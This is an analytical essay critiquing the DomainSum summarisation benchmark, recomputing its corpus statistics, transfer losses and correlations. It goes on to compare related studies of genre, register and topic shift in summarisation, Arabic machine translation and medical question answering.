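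Removing an outlier from only one level is unfair, since the other levels have outliers too. The *Post* is furthest from the mean among publishers on both measures, and Soccer is furthest among topics. Removing the most extreme dataset from every level gives these relative spreads:

| Measure | Genre | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Summary length | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
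| Coverage | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Density | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The order stays the same for the lengths, although the gap in document length between genres and publishers nearly closes. Coverage now varies more between publishers than between genres, and density varies more between topics than between publishers. The density figures are the least trustworthy because their units seem inconsistent even among the genres.

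One could defend the hierarchy by arguing that CNN/DailyMail is an outlier because news differs from the other genres. All five publishers and all five topics have higher coverage than any of the four genres outside news. The lowest coverage among the publishers and topics is 46.9%, for the *Post*, and the highest among the other genres is 36.0%, for WikiHow.

But news summaries don't always copy this much. Narayan and colleagues found that only about 64% of the words and 17% of the bigrams in the BBC's one-sentence summaries were copied from the articles. The share of copied trigrams can hardly be higher than that of bigrams, so n-gram coverage must be about 33% at most, which is roughly the same as for Reddit and SAMSum.

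Even among DomainSum's own publishers, the size of the apparent genre effect on copying also depends heavily on the style of the one outlet chosen to represent news. If the *Post* replaced CNN/DailyMail at the genre level, the relative spread of coverage between genres would be 0.21, almost the same as the 0.20 between publishers. With the *Daily News*, it would be 0.50.

### Summary length under a common guideline

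Summary length is the best evidence for a large genre effect. Its relative spread between genres is 1.01, and still 0.47 without PubMed. However, people wrote the summaries in the five collections for different purposes, and the summaries range from bullet points to abstracts. The differences in length could come from those purposes more than from the documents.

*GUMSum* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) contains 213 English texts with summaries, in twelve genres including news, academic writing, fiction, vlogs and spoken conversation. The researchers and about twenty students wrote the summaries under the same general rules, with some extra guidance for each genre. Each summary had to be a single sentence of at most 380 characters that could replace reading the text. Writers could not replace words from the text with synonyms or add information.

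The average summary length ranged from 35 tokens for academic texts to 67 for how-to guides. The relative spread across the twelve genres was 0.17, the same as the spread between DomainSum's publishers. News, academic texts, Reddit discussions, conversations and WikiHow guides roughly match DomainSum's genres. The relative spread across these five was 0.25, a quarter of the spread in DomainSum.

The one-sentence limit must have caused some of this reduction, so 0.25 isn't the effect genre would have without the limit. The order of the genres is more informative, because academic texts have the longest summaries in DomainSum but the shortest in GUMSum. PubMed's average of 209.5 tokens therefore seems to come from the conventions of abstracts, not from any special difficulty in shortening academic prose.

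This counts as a genre effect if the question is how well a system summarises papers for journals, because the system needs to learn the usual length of an abstract. But it is a change in p(y|x), and is weak evidence about whether the papers themselves are unfamiliar to a model. Using a common guideline for summaries removes much of the change in p(y|x) but leaves the differences between the source texts. One of Liu and Zeldes's evaluators found a travel guide much harder to summarise in one sentence than a vlog, because each sentence of the guide contained more information.

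The spread in compression between genres also depends on how researchers prepared the data. PubMed's ratio of 2.3 is the lowest in DomainSum, but Zhong and colleagues kept only each paper's introduction. If the full papers averaged, say, 3,000 tokens, the ratio would be about 14, close to that of CNN/DailyMail. The relative spread of compression between genres would then fall from 0.63 to 0.37, the same as between publishers. But the spread of document length would rise from 0.49 to about 1.15, so using full papers would shift the genre effect from compression to document length.

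### Vocabulary overlap gives a different order

Yuan and Zhang also compared the 10,000 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out stop words. Publishers share the most words, with overlaps consistently above 75%, and genres share the fewest, with overlaps mostly below 60%. The overlap between topics is mixed. This only partly fits the hierarchy, under which topics would share the most words and genres the fewest.

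Yuan and Zhang suggest that the publishers overlap because of "shared source characteristics", but shared subjects seem a more specific explanation. All five are American outlets that cover much the same elections, trials and disasters, and a word list without stop words mostly reflects subject matter. Sorting articles by topic separates the words that the publishers have in common. For example, soccer reports use "midfielder" and court reports use "prosecutor", but CNN and Fox publish both kinds of report.

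Low overlap between genres may also be due to differences in subject. PubMed papers and SAMSum chats differ in subject at least as obviously as in form, so the measure can't show how much of their difference is due to genre. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović et al., 2020) used the same kind of word list and found that news articles and Amazon reviews shared 40% of their words. It also found close matches between individual texts in different genres when the subject was the same, such as a review of the film *The Shop Around the Corner* and a news item recommending it for Christmas.

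Dataset size could also affect the order. In a small dataset, a list of 10,000 words must include words that occur only a few times, and chance largely determines which of these make the list. Gururangan and colleagues therefore used samples of comparable size: 50,000 documents for most domains and 150,000 for reviews, which are much shorter. Yuan and Zhang don't mention adjusting for dataset size.

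Multiplying the number of training documents by their average length shows how uneven the datasets are:

| Level | Smallest dataset | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | SAMSum, 1.9 million tokens | CNN/DailyMail, 222 million |
| Style | *Daily News*, 32 million | *New York Times*, 152 million |
| Topic | Soccer, 10 million | Family, 23 million |

Every publisher's dataset is larger than every topic's. If Yuan and Zhang used the full training sets, size alone would tend to raise the overlap between publishers relative to the overlap between topics. *Effective Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports generally higher overlaps between subject areas in large unlabelled corpora than in small labelled datasets, and attributes the difference to corpus size. However, it used lists of 50,000 words for the large corpora and 5,000 for the small ones, so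 list length may also have mattered.

A good check for DomainSum would be to cut all fifteen datasets to the same number of tokens and recalculate the overlaps. The overlap between two random samples from the same publisher would provide a baseline, since even they would not share all of their 10,000 words.

### A profile of each level

**Genre.** Document and summary lengths vary most, and summary length best separates the five genres from the other levels. Copying varies little outside CNN/DailyMail, where the other four genres have novelty between 87.8% and 90.5%. Somebody comparing two genres should therefore start with length, but also check who wrote the summaries and what instructions they followed. Grammatical features such as the frequency of "I" and "you" would probably be more useful than any of the eight measures for finding differences in the documents themselves.

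**Style.** Publishers differ most in how much they copy and condense, with the *Daily News* and the *Post* at opposite ends. Vocabulary varies little, and summary diversity even less, from 95.7% to 97.1%. Novelty is the best single measure at this level, as long as it is calculated with the same formula throughout.

Averages still hide some differences between publishers. Grusky and colleagues plotted coverage against density for each outlet's summaries in Newsroom and found that every outlet had its own pattern. Outlets with low compression tended to mix copying and rewriting, while those with high compression were more uniform. They had also removed pairs in which the summary copied a large amount of text exactly, since software had probably generated many of these. Some publishers' web pages may therefore contain more copying than DomainSum's averages suggest.

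**Topic.** Most of the eight measures change little between topics, and vocabulary is more likely to differ. Crime and Law have almost the same coverage (58.1% and 58.8%) and novelty (67.4% and 66.5%), as expected given how much their subjects overlap. Soccer is the exception, with the shortest articles and summaries, the most varied wording in both, and the least copying. Without Soccer, the standard deviation of coverage between topics drops from 4.4 points to 2.5.

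Match reports may be shorter and need more rewriting than other stories, or the difference may partly reflect the style of the *Daily Mail*, which probably published many of the match reports. Comparing soccer and crime stories from the *Mail* alone would separate the two explanations.

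## How far summarisation scores fall at each level

Yuan and Zhang tested whether differences in length, copying and vocabulary make a summariser's output worse by training models on one DomainSum domain and scoring them on others at the same level. They conclude that genre shifts are the hardest for models and topic shifts the easiest. The results support this fairly well for BART, a small language model from 2019, but much less clearly for Llama 3.1 8B, a larger one from 2024. Much of the genre effect also seems to come from the length and phrasing of the reference summaries.

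### Why the test set must stay fixed

When Yuan and Zhang trained and tested BART on the same publisher, it scored 55.1 ROUGE on Fox and 20.1 on *The Washington Post*. PEGASUS-X, another small summariser, scored 54.6 and 18.3. Shift between training and test articles can't explain the gap of about 35 points, which arises because the *Post*'s summaries are much harder to predict from its articles than Fox's are.

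The raw fall in a model's score from one domain to another therefore mixes difficulty with transfer loss. Let R(s, t) be the score on domain t of a model trained on domain s. Then

R(s, s) − R(s, t) = [R(s, s) − R(t, t)] + [R(t, t) − R(s, t)]

The left side is the raw fall. On the right, R(s, s) − R(t, t) is the difference in difficulty between the domains, and R(t, t) − R(s, t) is the transfer loss.

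BART trained on CNN scored 42.0 on CNN and 19.9 on the *Post*, a raw fall of 22.2 points. BART trained on the *Post* scored only 0.2 points better there, so nearly all of the fall was because the *Post* is harder to summarise. On Fox, the CNN-trained model scored 50.6, 8.6 points higher than on CNN. It still had a transfer loss of 4.4, because a Fox-trained model did better.

A model can show a large raw gap between two domains without being tuned on either. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), the summarisation win rates of base Llama 3.1 8B differed by 29 points between the source and target domains.

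A small transfer loss can mean that the target domain is hard to learn, rather than that the two domains are alike. The loss can't exceed what the model gains from training on the target, unless training on the source makes the model worse at the target than it was before any fine-tuning. Of the four other publishers, the *Post* differs most from CNN in compression, coverage and novelty, yet it has the smallest loss, probably because a model can learn little about how to predict the *Post*'s summaries, whichever publisher it trains on.

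### DomainSum's transfer experiment

Yuan and Zhang used one training source per level: CNN/DailyMail for genre, CNN for style and Soccer for topic. They sampled 10,000 training documents and 500 test documents from each domain, so that differences in dataset size would not distort the comparison. These are the ROUGE scores, with losses recomputed from them:

| Training source | Test domain | BART trained on test domain | BART trained on source | Loss | Llama trained on test domain | Llama trained on source | Loss |
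|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | PubMed | 20.70 | 19.39 | 1.31 | 24.10 | 21.45 | 2.65 |
| | Reddit | 20.86 | 12.33 | 8.53 | 13.31 | 10.73 | 2.58 |
| | SAMSum | 37.61 | 21.68 | 15.93 | 17.67 | 16.07 | 1.60 |
| | WikiHow | 24.73 | 16.39 | 8.34 | 19.78 | 14.87 | 4.91 |
| CNN | Fox News | 55.05 | 50.63 | 4.42 | 29.20 | 26.77 | 2.43 |
| | *Daily News* | 53.84 | 47.53 | 6.31 | 33.91 | 26.36 | 7.55 |
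| | *New York Times* | 25.38 | 22.69 | 2.69 | 16.33 | 14.64 | 1.69 |
| | *Washington Post* | 20.05 | 19.87 | 0.18 | 10.66 | 11.78 | −1.12 |
| Soccer | Crime | 31.45 | 29.78 | 1.67 | 28.18 | 23.73 | 4.45 |
| | Family | 30.45 | 30.05 | 0.40 | 24.35 | 24.22 | 0.13 |
| | Media | 27.56 | 27.20 | 0.36 | 23.11 | 21.18 | 1.93 |
| | Law | 31.50 | 30.15 | 1.35 | 27.39 | 24.58 | 2.81 |

Yuan and Zhang mark BART's result on Media as a gain, but 27.20 is lower than 27.56. They make the same mistake with BART's BERTScores on Fox and the *Post*. All three count as losses in the averages below.

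| Average transfer loss | Genre | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ROUGE points | 8.5 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| BART, share of ROUGE score | 31% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama, ROUGE points | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama, share of ROUGE score | 16% | 8% | 9% |
| BART, BERTScore points | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama, BERTScore points | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For BART, all three measures give the order that Yuan and Zhang expected. Llama loses nearly the same number of ROUGE points at every level. As a share of the score, its genre loss is still the largest, but the order of style and topic depends on the averaging method. The 8% for style and 9% for topic are each averages of four percentages. Dividing the total loss at each level by the total score instead gives 16% for genre, 12% for style and 9% for topic, which is the expected order. Most of this difference comes from the *Post*, where a gain of 1.12 points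 is more than a tenth of a very low score.

### How firm the order is

The levels overlap a lot, even for BART, but the averages don't show this. BART loses less on PubMed (1.3 points) than on three of the four publishers, and less than on Crime and Law. SAMSum alone accounts for almost half of the total genre loss.

Some of the small losses may also be chance. Suppose, as a rough guess, that the difference between two models' scores on a single document has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average difference over 500 documents would have a standard error of about 0.45, so a loss below 0.9 could easily be noise. BART's losses on Family, Media and the *Post* are all below that.

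The choice of training sources matters more. The experiment started from an unusual genre (CNN/DailyMail, the outlier in copying) and an unusual topic (Soccer, the outlier on most measures), but an ordinary publisher (CNN, with a coverage of 63.4% against a mean of 64.2%). This probably makes style shifts look milder than they would from the *Post* or the *Daily News*. Training on every domain and testing on every other one would settle this, but would take 20 transfers per level instead of four.

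The Llama results have a more basic problem, which is that fine-tuning Llama on a domain lowered its score on that domain for 7 of the 15 datasets. On SAMSum, the score fell from 26.1 to 17.7. Yuan and Zhang fine-tuned Llama with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They went through the training examples 20 times, compared with 4 for BART, and used a learning rate ten times as high. They seem to have used only 1,000 examples for Llama. These settings may well have caused overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

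A transfer loss measured from such a weak baseline is hard to interpret. Llama's loss of 1.6 on SAMSum looks small only because training on SAMSum itself had already damaged the model. Comparing the transferred models with the untuned Llama gives a different picture:

| Llama trained on | Tested on | Average change from untuned Llama (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Four other genres | −3.2 |
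| CNN | Four other publishers | +2.6 |
| Soccer | Four other topics | −3.5 |

Fine-tuning on another publisher raised scores, while fine-tuning on another topic lowered them slightly more than fine-tuning on another genre. But the Soccer-trained model also scored 1.9 points below the untuned one on soccer stories, so at least part of the drop at the topic level came from the fine-tuning itself rather than from the change in topic.

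Llama lost 2.3 points across topics and BART lost 0.9, although Yuan and Zhang suggest that Llama has better potential to generalise than BART, particularly across styles and topics. Llama's advantage in transfer loss is largest for genre. Even there, the transferred BART had higher ROUGE scores than the transferred Llama on 11 of the 12 test sets.

Yuan and Zhang released DomainSum as a preprint in October 2024, and all the models they tested date from that year or earlier. BART's results are useful for understanding small models that learn summarisation from one dataset, but may not help much in judging current systems that follow detailed instructions.

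### The length and form of the expected summary

A model trained on CNN/DailyMail learns to write summaries of about 58 tokens, the length of the reference summaries. SAMSum's reference summaries average 23 tokens, so the model could interpret a chat perfectly and still score badly because it learned a different convention for summaries.

Researchers usually report the F1 version of ROUGE, which penalises both missing words and extra ones. If a summary has c words, its reference has r words and m of them match, then

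F1 = 2m / (c + r)

A summary of c tokens and a reference of r tokens can share no more tokens than the shorter text contains, so unigram F1 can't exceed 2 · min(c, r) / (c + r). For a 58-token summary and a 23-token reference, this limit is 46/81, or about 57 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The limit for bigrams is nearly the same.

Multiplying each in-domain BART score by this factor gives a rough prediction of the score if only summary length changed. The prediction assumes that the CNN/DailyMail model produces 58 tokens for any input, that a model trained on the test genre produces summaries as long as the references, and that the two models are otherwise equally accurate.

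| Test genre | Mean reference length (tokens) | BART trained on test genre | Predicted from length alone | BART trained on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum | 23.1 | 37.6 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| Reddit | 28.0 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| WikiHow | 62.2 | 24.7 | 23.8 | 16.4 |
| PubMed | 209.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 19.4 |

The prediction is very close for SAMSum and fairly close for Reddit. A length mismatch could therefore explain most of the loss on these two genres, where scores fall furthest. This is not proof, because a longer summary should also catch a few extra matches, and checking the assumption would require the actual lengths of the transferred summaries. Cutting those summaries to 23 tokens and scoring them again would be a direct test.

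WikiHow's references are about as long as CNN/DailyMail's, so length can't explain the WikiHow result. But WikiHow's references list the main steps of a guide, usually as commands, and a model trained on news would tend to write statements. For PubMed, the predicted fall is far too large. Perhaps both BART models wrote much less than a full abstract, for example because of a cap on output length, so neither could match the references.

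Two-shot prompting provides separate evidence, because two worked examples can show a model how long a chat summary should be and how to phrase it, but can hardly teach it to understand chats. Averaged over the five models that Yuan and Zhang prompted, the examples raised ROUGE by 4.4 points on SAMSum, 3.3 on Reddit, 2.1 on WikiHow and only 0.4 on PubMed, and lowered it by 0.2 on CNN/DailyMail. The gains on SAMSum and Reddit are large relative to the scores, although Yuan and Zhang describe the improvements at the genre level as limited. GPT-4o mini's score on Reddit, for example, rose by nearly half, from 10.9 to 16.1.

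The results for publishers fit this explanation less well. The publishers' summaries are also short, at 23 to 36 tokens, yet two examples made almost no difference for GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B or Gemma 1.1 7B. Only the two Llama models improved, by 1.7 and 3.7 points on average. The summaries may differ mostly in which passages the publisher copies, and a model can learn little about that from two random examples. Training on thousands of examples does help. BART trained on Fox beat GPT-4o mini there by 36 points, although this doesn't show that BART understands Fox's articles better.

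DomainSum includes two sets of news from CNN's website. CNN/DailyMail uses bullet points as summaries, and the style-level CNN set uses web descriptions. GPT-4o mini scored 24.8 on CNN/DailyMail and 16.8 on the style-level set, while BART, after training on each, scored 28.4 and 42.0. The type of summary again seems to matter more than the type of article, although the *Daily Mail* articles in the first set complicate the comparison.

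This mechanism would also produce the order of the levels. The five genres have different conventions for summaries, the five publishers share a broad format but copy to different degrees, and the five topics have nearly the same format. The loss on chats matters to anyone who installs a news summariser in a messaging app. But if the cause is length, a one-line instruction might fix much of it, whereas a model that couldn't follow informal conversation would need more than that.

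### Correlations with the corpus statistics

Yuan and Zhang also tested whether the eight corpus statistics predict how well models do. For each dataset, they averaged the ROUGE scores from zero-shot prompting, two-shot prompting and fine-tuning. They then correlated this average with each statistic, separately for each level. Eight of the 24 correlations were statistically significant: six at the style level, two at the topic level and none at the genre level.

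Each correlation is calculated from only five datasets, so it must be beyond about ±0.88 to reach the usual 5% threshold. In 24 tests of unrelated numbers, about one would reach that threshold by chance. A standard correction for making 24 tests raises the required correlation to about ±0.985. Among publishers, coverage (0.994) and novelty (−0.997) still meet this requirement.

Summary diversity has a reported style-level correlation of −0.998, which would also pass, but recalculating it from the published averages gives about −0.23. The other style-level correlations come out close to the reported ones, so this is probably a mistake in one cell. The discrepancy matters because Yuan and Zhang single out summary diversity as having the strongest negative correlation.

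Within each of the two levels, the remaining significant results are closely related and may reflect a single pattern. Coverage and novelty both measure copying, and their correlation across the five publishers is −0.997. At the topic level, the significant measures are summary length (0.886) and summary diversity (−0.929). Longer summaries are almost automatically less diverse, and these two measures have a correlation of −0.98 with each other.

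At the style level, models tend to score higher on publishers whose summaries copy more from the article. This is nearly inevitable, because most summarisers reuse the article's words, which raises ROUGE scores whenever the reference summary reuses them too.

These correlations describe how difficult each dataset is, not how well models transfer, because they use scores from prompted models and from models trained on the test domain. BART's transfer loss from CNN does rise steadily with the target's coverage, from 0.2 on the *Post* to 6.3 on the *Daily News*. But there are only four data points, and a high in-domain score also has further to fall. A better analysis would adjust for difficulty before looking at the distance between domains, as Li and colleagues did.

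### Studies with other metrics

If ROUGE exaggerates how much a change in convention lowers scores, other measures should show smaller drops. DeLucia and Dredze (2025), in *Can one size fit all?*, studied this for summaries of several documents at once, comparing news articles, scientific papers and Reddit conversations, which differ in both genre and topic. Besides ROUGE, they used UniEval, a trained model that grades several qualities of a summary. Its relevance score compares the content of the whole summary with the reference.

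They report changes relative to each model's score on its own training domain, which are raw falls and not transfer losses. The separate scores they publish allow a comparison on one fixed test set. These are the results on Reddit conversations for three fine-tuned systems, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| System | ROUGE-L, trained on conversations | ROUGE-L, trained on news | Relevance, trained on conversations | Relevance, trained on news |
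|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvoSumm | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Summ^N | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

Training on news seriously hurt all three systems' ROUGE-L scores but improved their relevance scores. Length probably explains part of the disagreement. The news summaries in this study average 217 tokens and the Reddit summaries 58. DeLucia and Dredze also set a minimum of 400 tokens for the final stage of the news-trained Summ^N. If they kept that setting for Reddit, the system's F1 could not have exceeded about 0.25, even if its output included every reference word.

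The relevance scores may be biased in the other direction, because UniEval was trained on data from CNN/DailyMail and may score text higher when it sounds like news. It gives human-written scientific summaries only 0.43 for coherence, against 0.80 for human-written news summaries. But the systems clearly carried over the form of their training summaries. In one example, a news-trained system filled its summary of a Reddit thread with quotations, while a science-trained system inserted citations.

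DeLucia and Dredze gave Llama 3.1 8B one example from the source domain instead of fine-tuning it. On each fixed test set, an example from the wrong domain changed the model's relevance score by at most 0.04. Giving one example is a much milder treatment than 20 rounds of training, and it seems closer to how people use large models now.

In *Can Smaller LLMs do better?*, Afzal, Kumawat and Matthes (2025) trained adapters, small sets of added parameters, for Llama 3 8B on 14 datasets from science, medicine, law and news. They tested the adapters on 100 new documents from each field. They scored the summaries with ROUGE and, for factual accuracy, with FActScore, which breaks a summary into small claims and checks what share of them the source supports.

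The best adapter from the same field beat the best cross-field option on ROUGE every time, by 2.7 to 7.8 points. On FActScore, the cross-field option did better for science (97.5% against 94.9%) and news (95.6% against 89.1%), but slightly worse for medicine and law. Compared with the untuned model, the best same-field adapter raised ROUGE and lowered FActScore in all four fields. One would expect this if the adapters mainly taught the model what a field's summaries look like.

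The comparison between fields is flawed because every cross-field result combines two or three adapters, while the best same-field results all use one. Combining adapters seems to hurt performance in itself. Among results that combine adapters, the cross-field ones have higher ROUGE than the same-field ones in science, law and news, and lower ROUGE only in medicine. Much of the apparent transfer loss may therefore come from combining adapters.

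Afzal and colleagues also asked two experts per field to compare summaries of 25 documents. The experts rated the cross-field summary as at least as good as the same-field one in only 12% of cases for science and 10% for news, but in 40% for medicine and 64% for law. The science and news ratings suggest that the quality loss is not just an artefact of ROUGE, even though the FActScores were better. The merged adapters could also have caused the loss.

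In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), human annotators judged summaries of news, government reports, medical papers, booking conversations, meetings and interviews, with 25 documents from each genre. They checked whether each sentence was faithful to the source and whether the summary covered a list of key facts that the researchers had tailored to the genre, so a summary didn't have to match any particular wording.

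Min and colleagues then calculated a "domain stability" score from the relative spread of each system's results across the six genres. A higher score means more even results. In English, six large language models scored between 84.6 and 89.3, and a fine-tuned BART scored 79.2. The score appears to be 100 minus the average relative spread, which would mean GPT-4o's results varied by about 11%. GPT-4o mini's zero-shot ROUGE scores across DomainSum's five genres have a relative spread of 32%. The comparison is loose because the models and genres differ, but it fits the idea that wording and length inflate the differences between genres. Some of the 11% must also come from differences in difficulty between genres, because these are raw scores with no model trained on each genre for reference.

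### Variation between repeated summaries

Most of these studies score one summary per document, although a language model that samples words from its predicted probabilities will write a different summary each time. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had three small models summarise 32 news articles, 32 medical papers and 32 Indian court judgments, 100 times each with the same prompt. For one news article, the BERTScore of Llama's summaries ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

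Bhatnagar and colleagues define stability as 1 minus the largest difference between any two scores for the same document, and rate a model by its least stable document. By BERTScore, no genre was consistently the least stable:

| Model | News | Medical papers | Court judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

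This measure depends on the worst case among 32 documents, so it exaggerates the effect on a benchmark average. For one news article examined more closely, the standard deviation of BERTScore was at most 0.035. With 500 test documents and that much variation in each, random wording would shift the average by only about 0.0016.

Repeating the training is probably more important than regenerating the summaries. A fine-tuned model's score also depends on the random order of its training examples. This affects all 500 test documents, so a larger test set wouldn't average it out. Training each DomainSum model several times would show whether BART's 0.9-point drop at the topic level, or the 0.3-point differences between levels for Llama, are larger than the variation between training runs.

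## Genre and register effects when content is held constant

In DomainSum, BART's performance dropped more when the genre changed than when the publisher or topic did, but the genres also differed in subject and in the kind of summary expected. Changing the form while keeping the content fixed measures the effect of form more cleanly. The best examples come from translation and medical question answering.

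### News articles and the comments below them

Van der Wees and colleagues measured how well a phrase-based system translated Gen&Topic, their set of Arabic news articles paired with readers' comments. Neural networks have since replaced such systems, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scores are in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure that counts how many of a translation's n-grams also occur in a human translation and penalises output that is too short.

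| Topic | News | Comments | Gap | Both genres together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 19.2 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
| Economy | 19.9 | 15.9 | 4.0 | 18.9 |
| Health | 19.3 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 18.8 |
| Politics | 21.3 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 18.2 |
| Security | 19.3 | 16.2 | 3.1 | 18.5 |
| All | 19.9 | 16.0 | 3.9 | 18.9 |

Van der Wees and colleagues found that news scored 3.9 points above comments. With the genres combined, two topics differed by 0.6 points on average and by 1.1 at most. They conclude that genre is the larger challenge and attribute the entire 3.9 points to it.

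When the genres are scored separately, politics has the highest score of any topic in news and the lowest in comments, so combining the genres hides most of its effect. Among comments, two topics differ by 2.0 points on average and by up to 4.1, slightly more than the gap between the genres. Among news articles, the average difference is 1.0. Genre still matters more than topic on average, but its effect depends heavily on the topic.

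Dialect may explain part of the politics result. Some of the articles covered elections in Egypt, and the comments often contained the Egyptian future tense, which the system had not learned. A different year's news might have produced a smaller gap.

### Coverage of words and phrases

A phrase-based system extracts a table of short Arabic phrases and their English translations from its training data. It divides each new sentence into phrases from the table and picks a translation for each. A bad translation may be a coverage error, where the right English phrase is missing from the table, or a scoring error, where the table contains the right phrase but the system picks another.

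To measure coverage, van der Wees and colleagues matched each phrase in the test sentences with its counterpart in the human translation. They then checked how many Arabic phrases were in the table at all, and how many were there with that translation:

| Words in Arabic phrase | Phrase in table: news | Comments | Phrase and translation in table: news | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 73.8% | 56.2% |
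| 2 | 81.4% | 74.7% | 39.4% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 41.8% | 36.0% | 13.7% | 8.7% |

Coverage varied much less across topics than across genres. For single words with their translations, it ranged from 60.8% for politics to 66.2% for culture. Because the training data were balanced by genre, a shortage of comments can't explain their lower coverage. The language of the comments is probably more varied, so the same amount of training text covers less of it.

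Unknown Arabic words are only a small part of the problem. The table contained 97.2% of the single words in comments, but it had the human translator's choice of English for only 56.2%. The translators may have paraphrased loosely worded comments more freely than news, which would make their English less likely to match the table. With only one human translation per sentence, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this.

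A bilingual annotator also classified the unknown words in 500 sentences. In news, 78% were rare but correct words, such as names and technical terms, and 6% were spelling errors. In comments, only 10% were rare words, while 43% were spelling errors, 12% were colloquial spellings like "volunteeeers" and 9% were dialect. Unseen inflected forms made up 17% in both genres. The percentages suggest totals of about 18 unknown words in news and 122 in comments, so the news breakdown is rough, but comments had far more unknown words.

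If scoring errors were the main cause, making the system prefer phrases typical of the genre should narrow the gap between news and comments. Van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz (2015), in *Translation Model Adaptation Using Genre-Revealing Text Features*, tried this with clues such as first-person pronouns, exclamation marks and emoticons. Their best version raised the news score from 21.5 to 21.9 and the comments score from 17.2 to 17.5, so the gap did not shrink. This fits the coverage explanation, because changing which known phrases the system prefers cannot add missing ones.

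Adding suitable training texts can greatly improve scores in one register. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes a translation system for an Amazonian language. The developers added 3,408 sentence pairs to the training data, a third of them from speech. Scores on speech rose by 23.7 to 27.0 points on chrF++, a 0–100 measure of shared character and word sequences, while scores on written text changed by less than one point. Speech and writing were not matched for topic, so new subject matter may account for some of the gain.

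The developers also tried putting a tag in front of conversational inputs to name their source. The tag raised the score on speech by 2.3 points but lowered it on legal text by 0.7. The system also came to depend on the tag, and its speech score fell sharply to 26 without it.

### The same medical questions in four registers

Mishra and colleagues controlled content more tightly by having Claude rewrite the same exam questions and answers in several registers. They trained a linear probe to detect false answers using only textbook prose. Its AUROC, averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, was 0.775 on new questions in that register. It fell to 0.728 in a patient's plain language, 0.696 in online slang and 0.631 in clinical shorthand.

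They also measured the effect of changing the medical specialty or the source of the questions. MMLU-medical consists of the medical subjects from a broad multiple-choice test, and MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Register | 0.10 |
| Source: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The range of registers in the training data seems to matter here too. When the probe was trained on an equal mix of the four registers, its AUROC rose by 0.06 on average on the three non-textbook registers and fell by at most about 0.03 on textbook prose.

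The register figure is probably too low for practical purposes. A probe can use activations from any of a language model's layers, and Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each register by looking at the test results, which someone deploying a probe could not do. When they chose the layer using textbook questions alone, the average drop was 0.16. Their main tests on MMLU-medical and MedMCQA also used a layer chosen on textbook questions, so 0.16 is arguably the fairer figure to compare with the drops of 0.12 and 0.21 on those tests. By that comparison, changing register causes a larger drop than moving to MMLU-medical.

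Several checks suggest that the register effect is not specific to Claude's rewrites. With Gemini as the rewriter, the average drop was 0.079, though this check covered only 100 questions. For one of the four models, the drop was 0.012 instead of 0.104. Removing the rewrites of wrong answers that a judge model rejected as unfaithful changed the average by at most 0.0023, whether the judge was strict and rejected 40% of the wrong-answer rewrites or lenient and rejected only one.

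On 84 questions from a public forum, the probe scored 0.695 and 0.680 with the two larger models, close to its scores on Claude's imitation of patients. With the two smaller models it scored 0.606 and 0.542, the latter barely above chance. The questions were real, but Claude wrote the true and false answers based on doctors' replies. The check supports the result for natural questions, at least with the larger models, but did not test natural answers.

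### Tests of models' answers

A probe measures what a classifier can extract from a model, which may differ from what the model answers. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested the answers of 12 open models on 1,000 cases from the same US exam collection. Gemini retold each case in a clinical voice and in two patients' voices, one shaped by worries about money and work and the other by family and tradition. Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice but 54.6% and 53.1% in the patients' voices, and every model did worse with both patients' voices than with the clinical one.

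In one case, a patient with a type of dementia says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." The clinical version reports no hallucinations. Eight of 11 models gave the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but when given the patient's version, eight chose Lewy body dementia, which is associated with visual hallucinations.

The patients' versions were over twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some medically relevant detail. But the accuracy penalty did not grow with length or with the number of added details. In 84 of the retellings about money and work, Gemini also copied in the whole original case, and accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice, so missing facts can't be the full explanation.

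Singh and colleagues do not claim that register alone causes the penalty. They generated the patients' versions with a setting that makes wording more random, and switched from third to first person. A neutral retelling made with the same setting would be a useful control. In a separate experiment, they had each model restate the patient's account as a clinical case before answering. This cut the average penalty from 9.8 to 4.7 points, although part of the gain came from giving the model the exam's original question sentence.

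*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (Truong, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used language models to rewrite three benchmarks in the styles of many imagined people and, to control for the effect of rewriting itself, in standard American English. Most of the personal styles produced lower scores than standard prompts, and some did badly with nearly all ten models tested. A second model checked that the rewritten text still supported the right answer, so lost information is a less likely cause.

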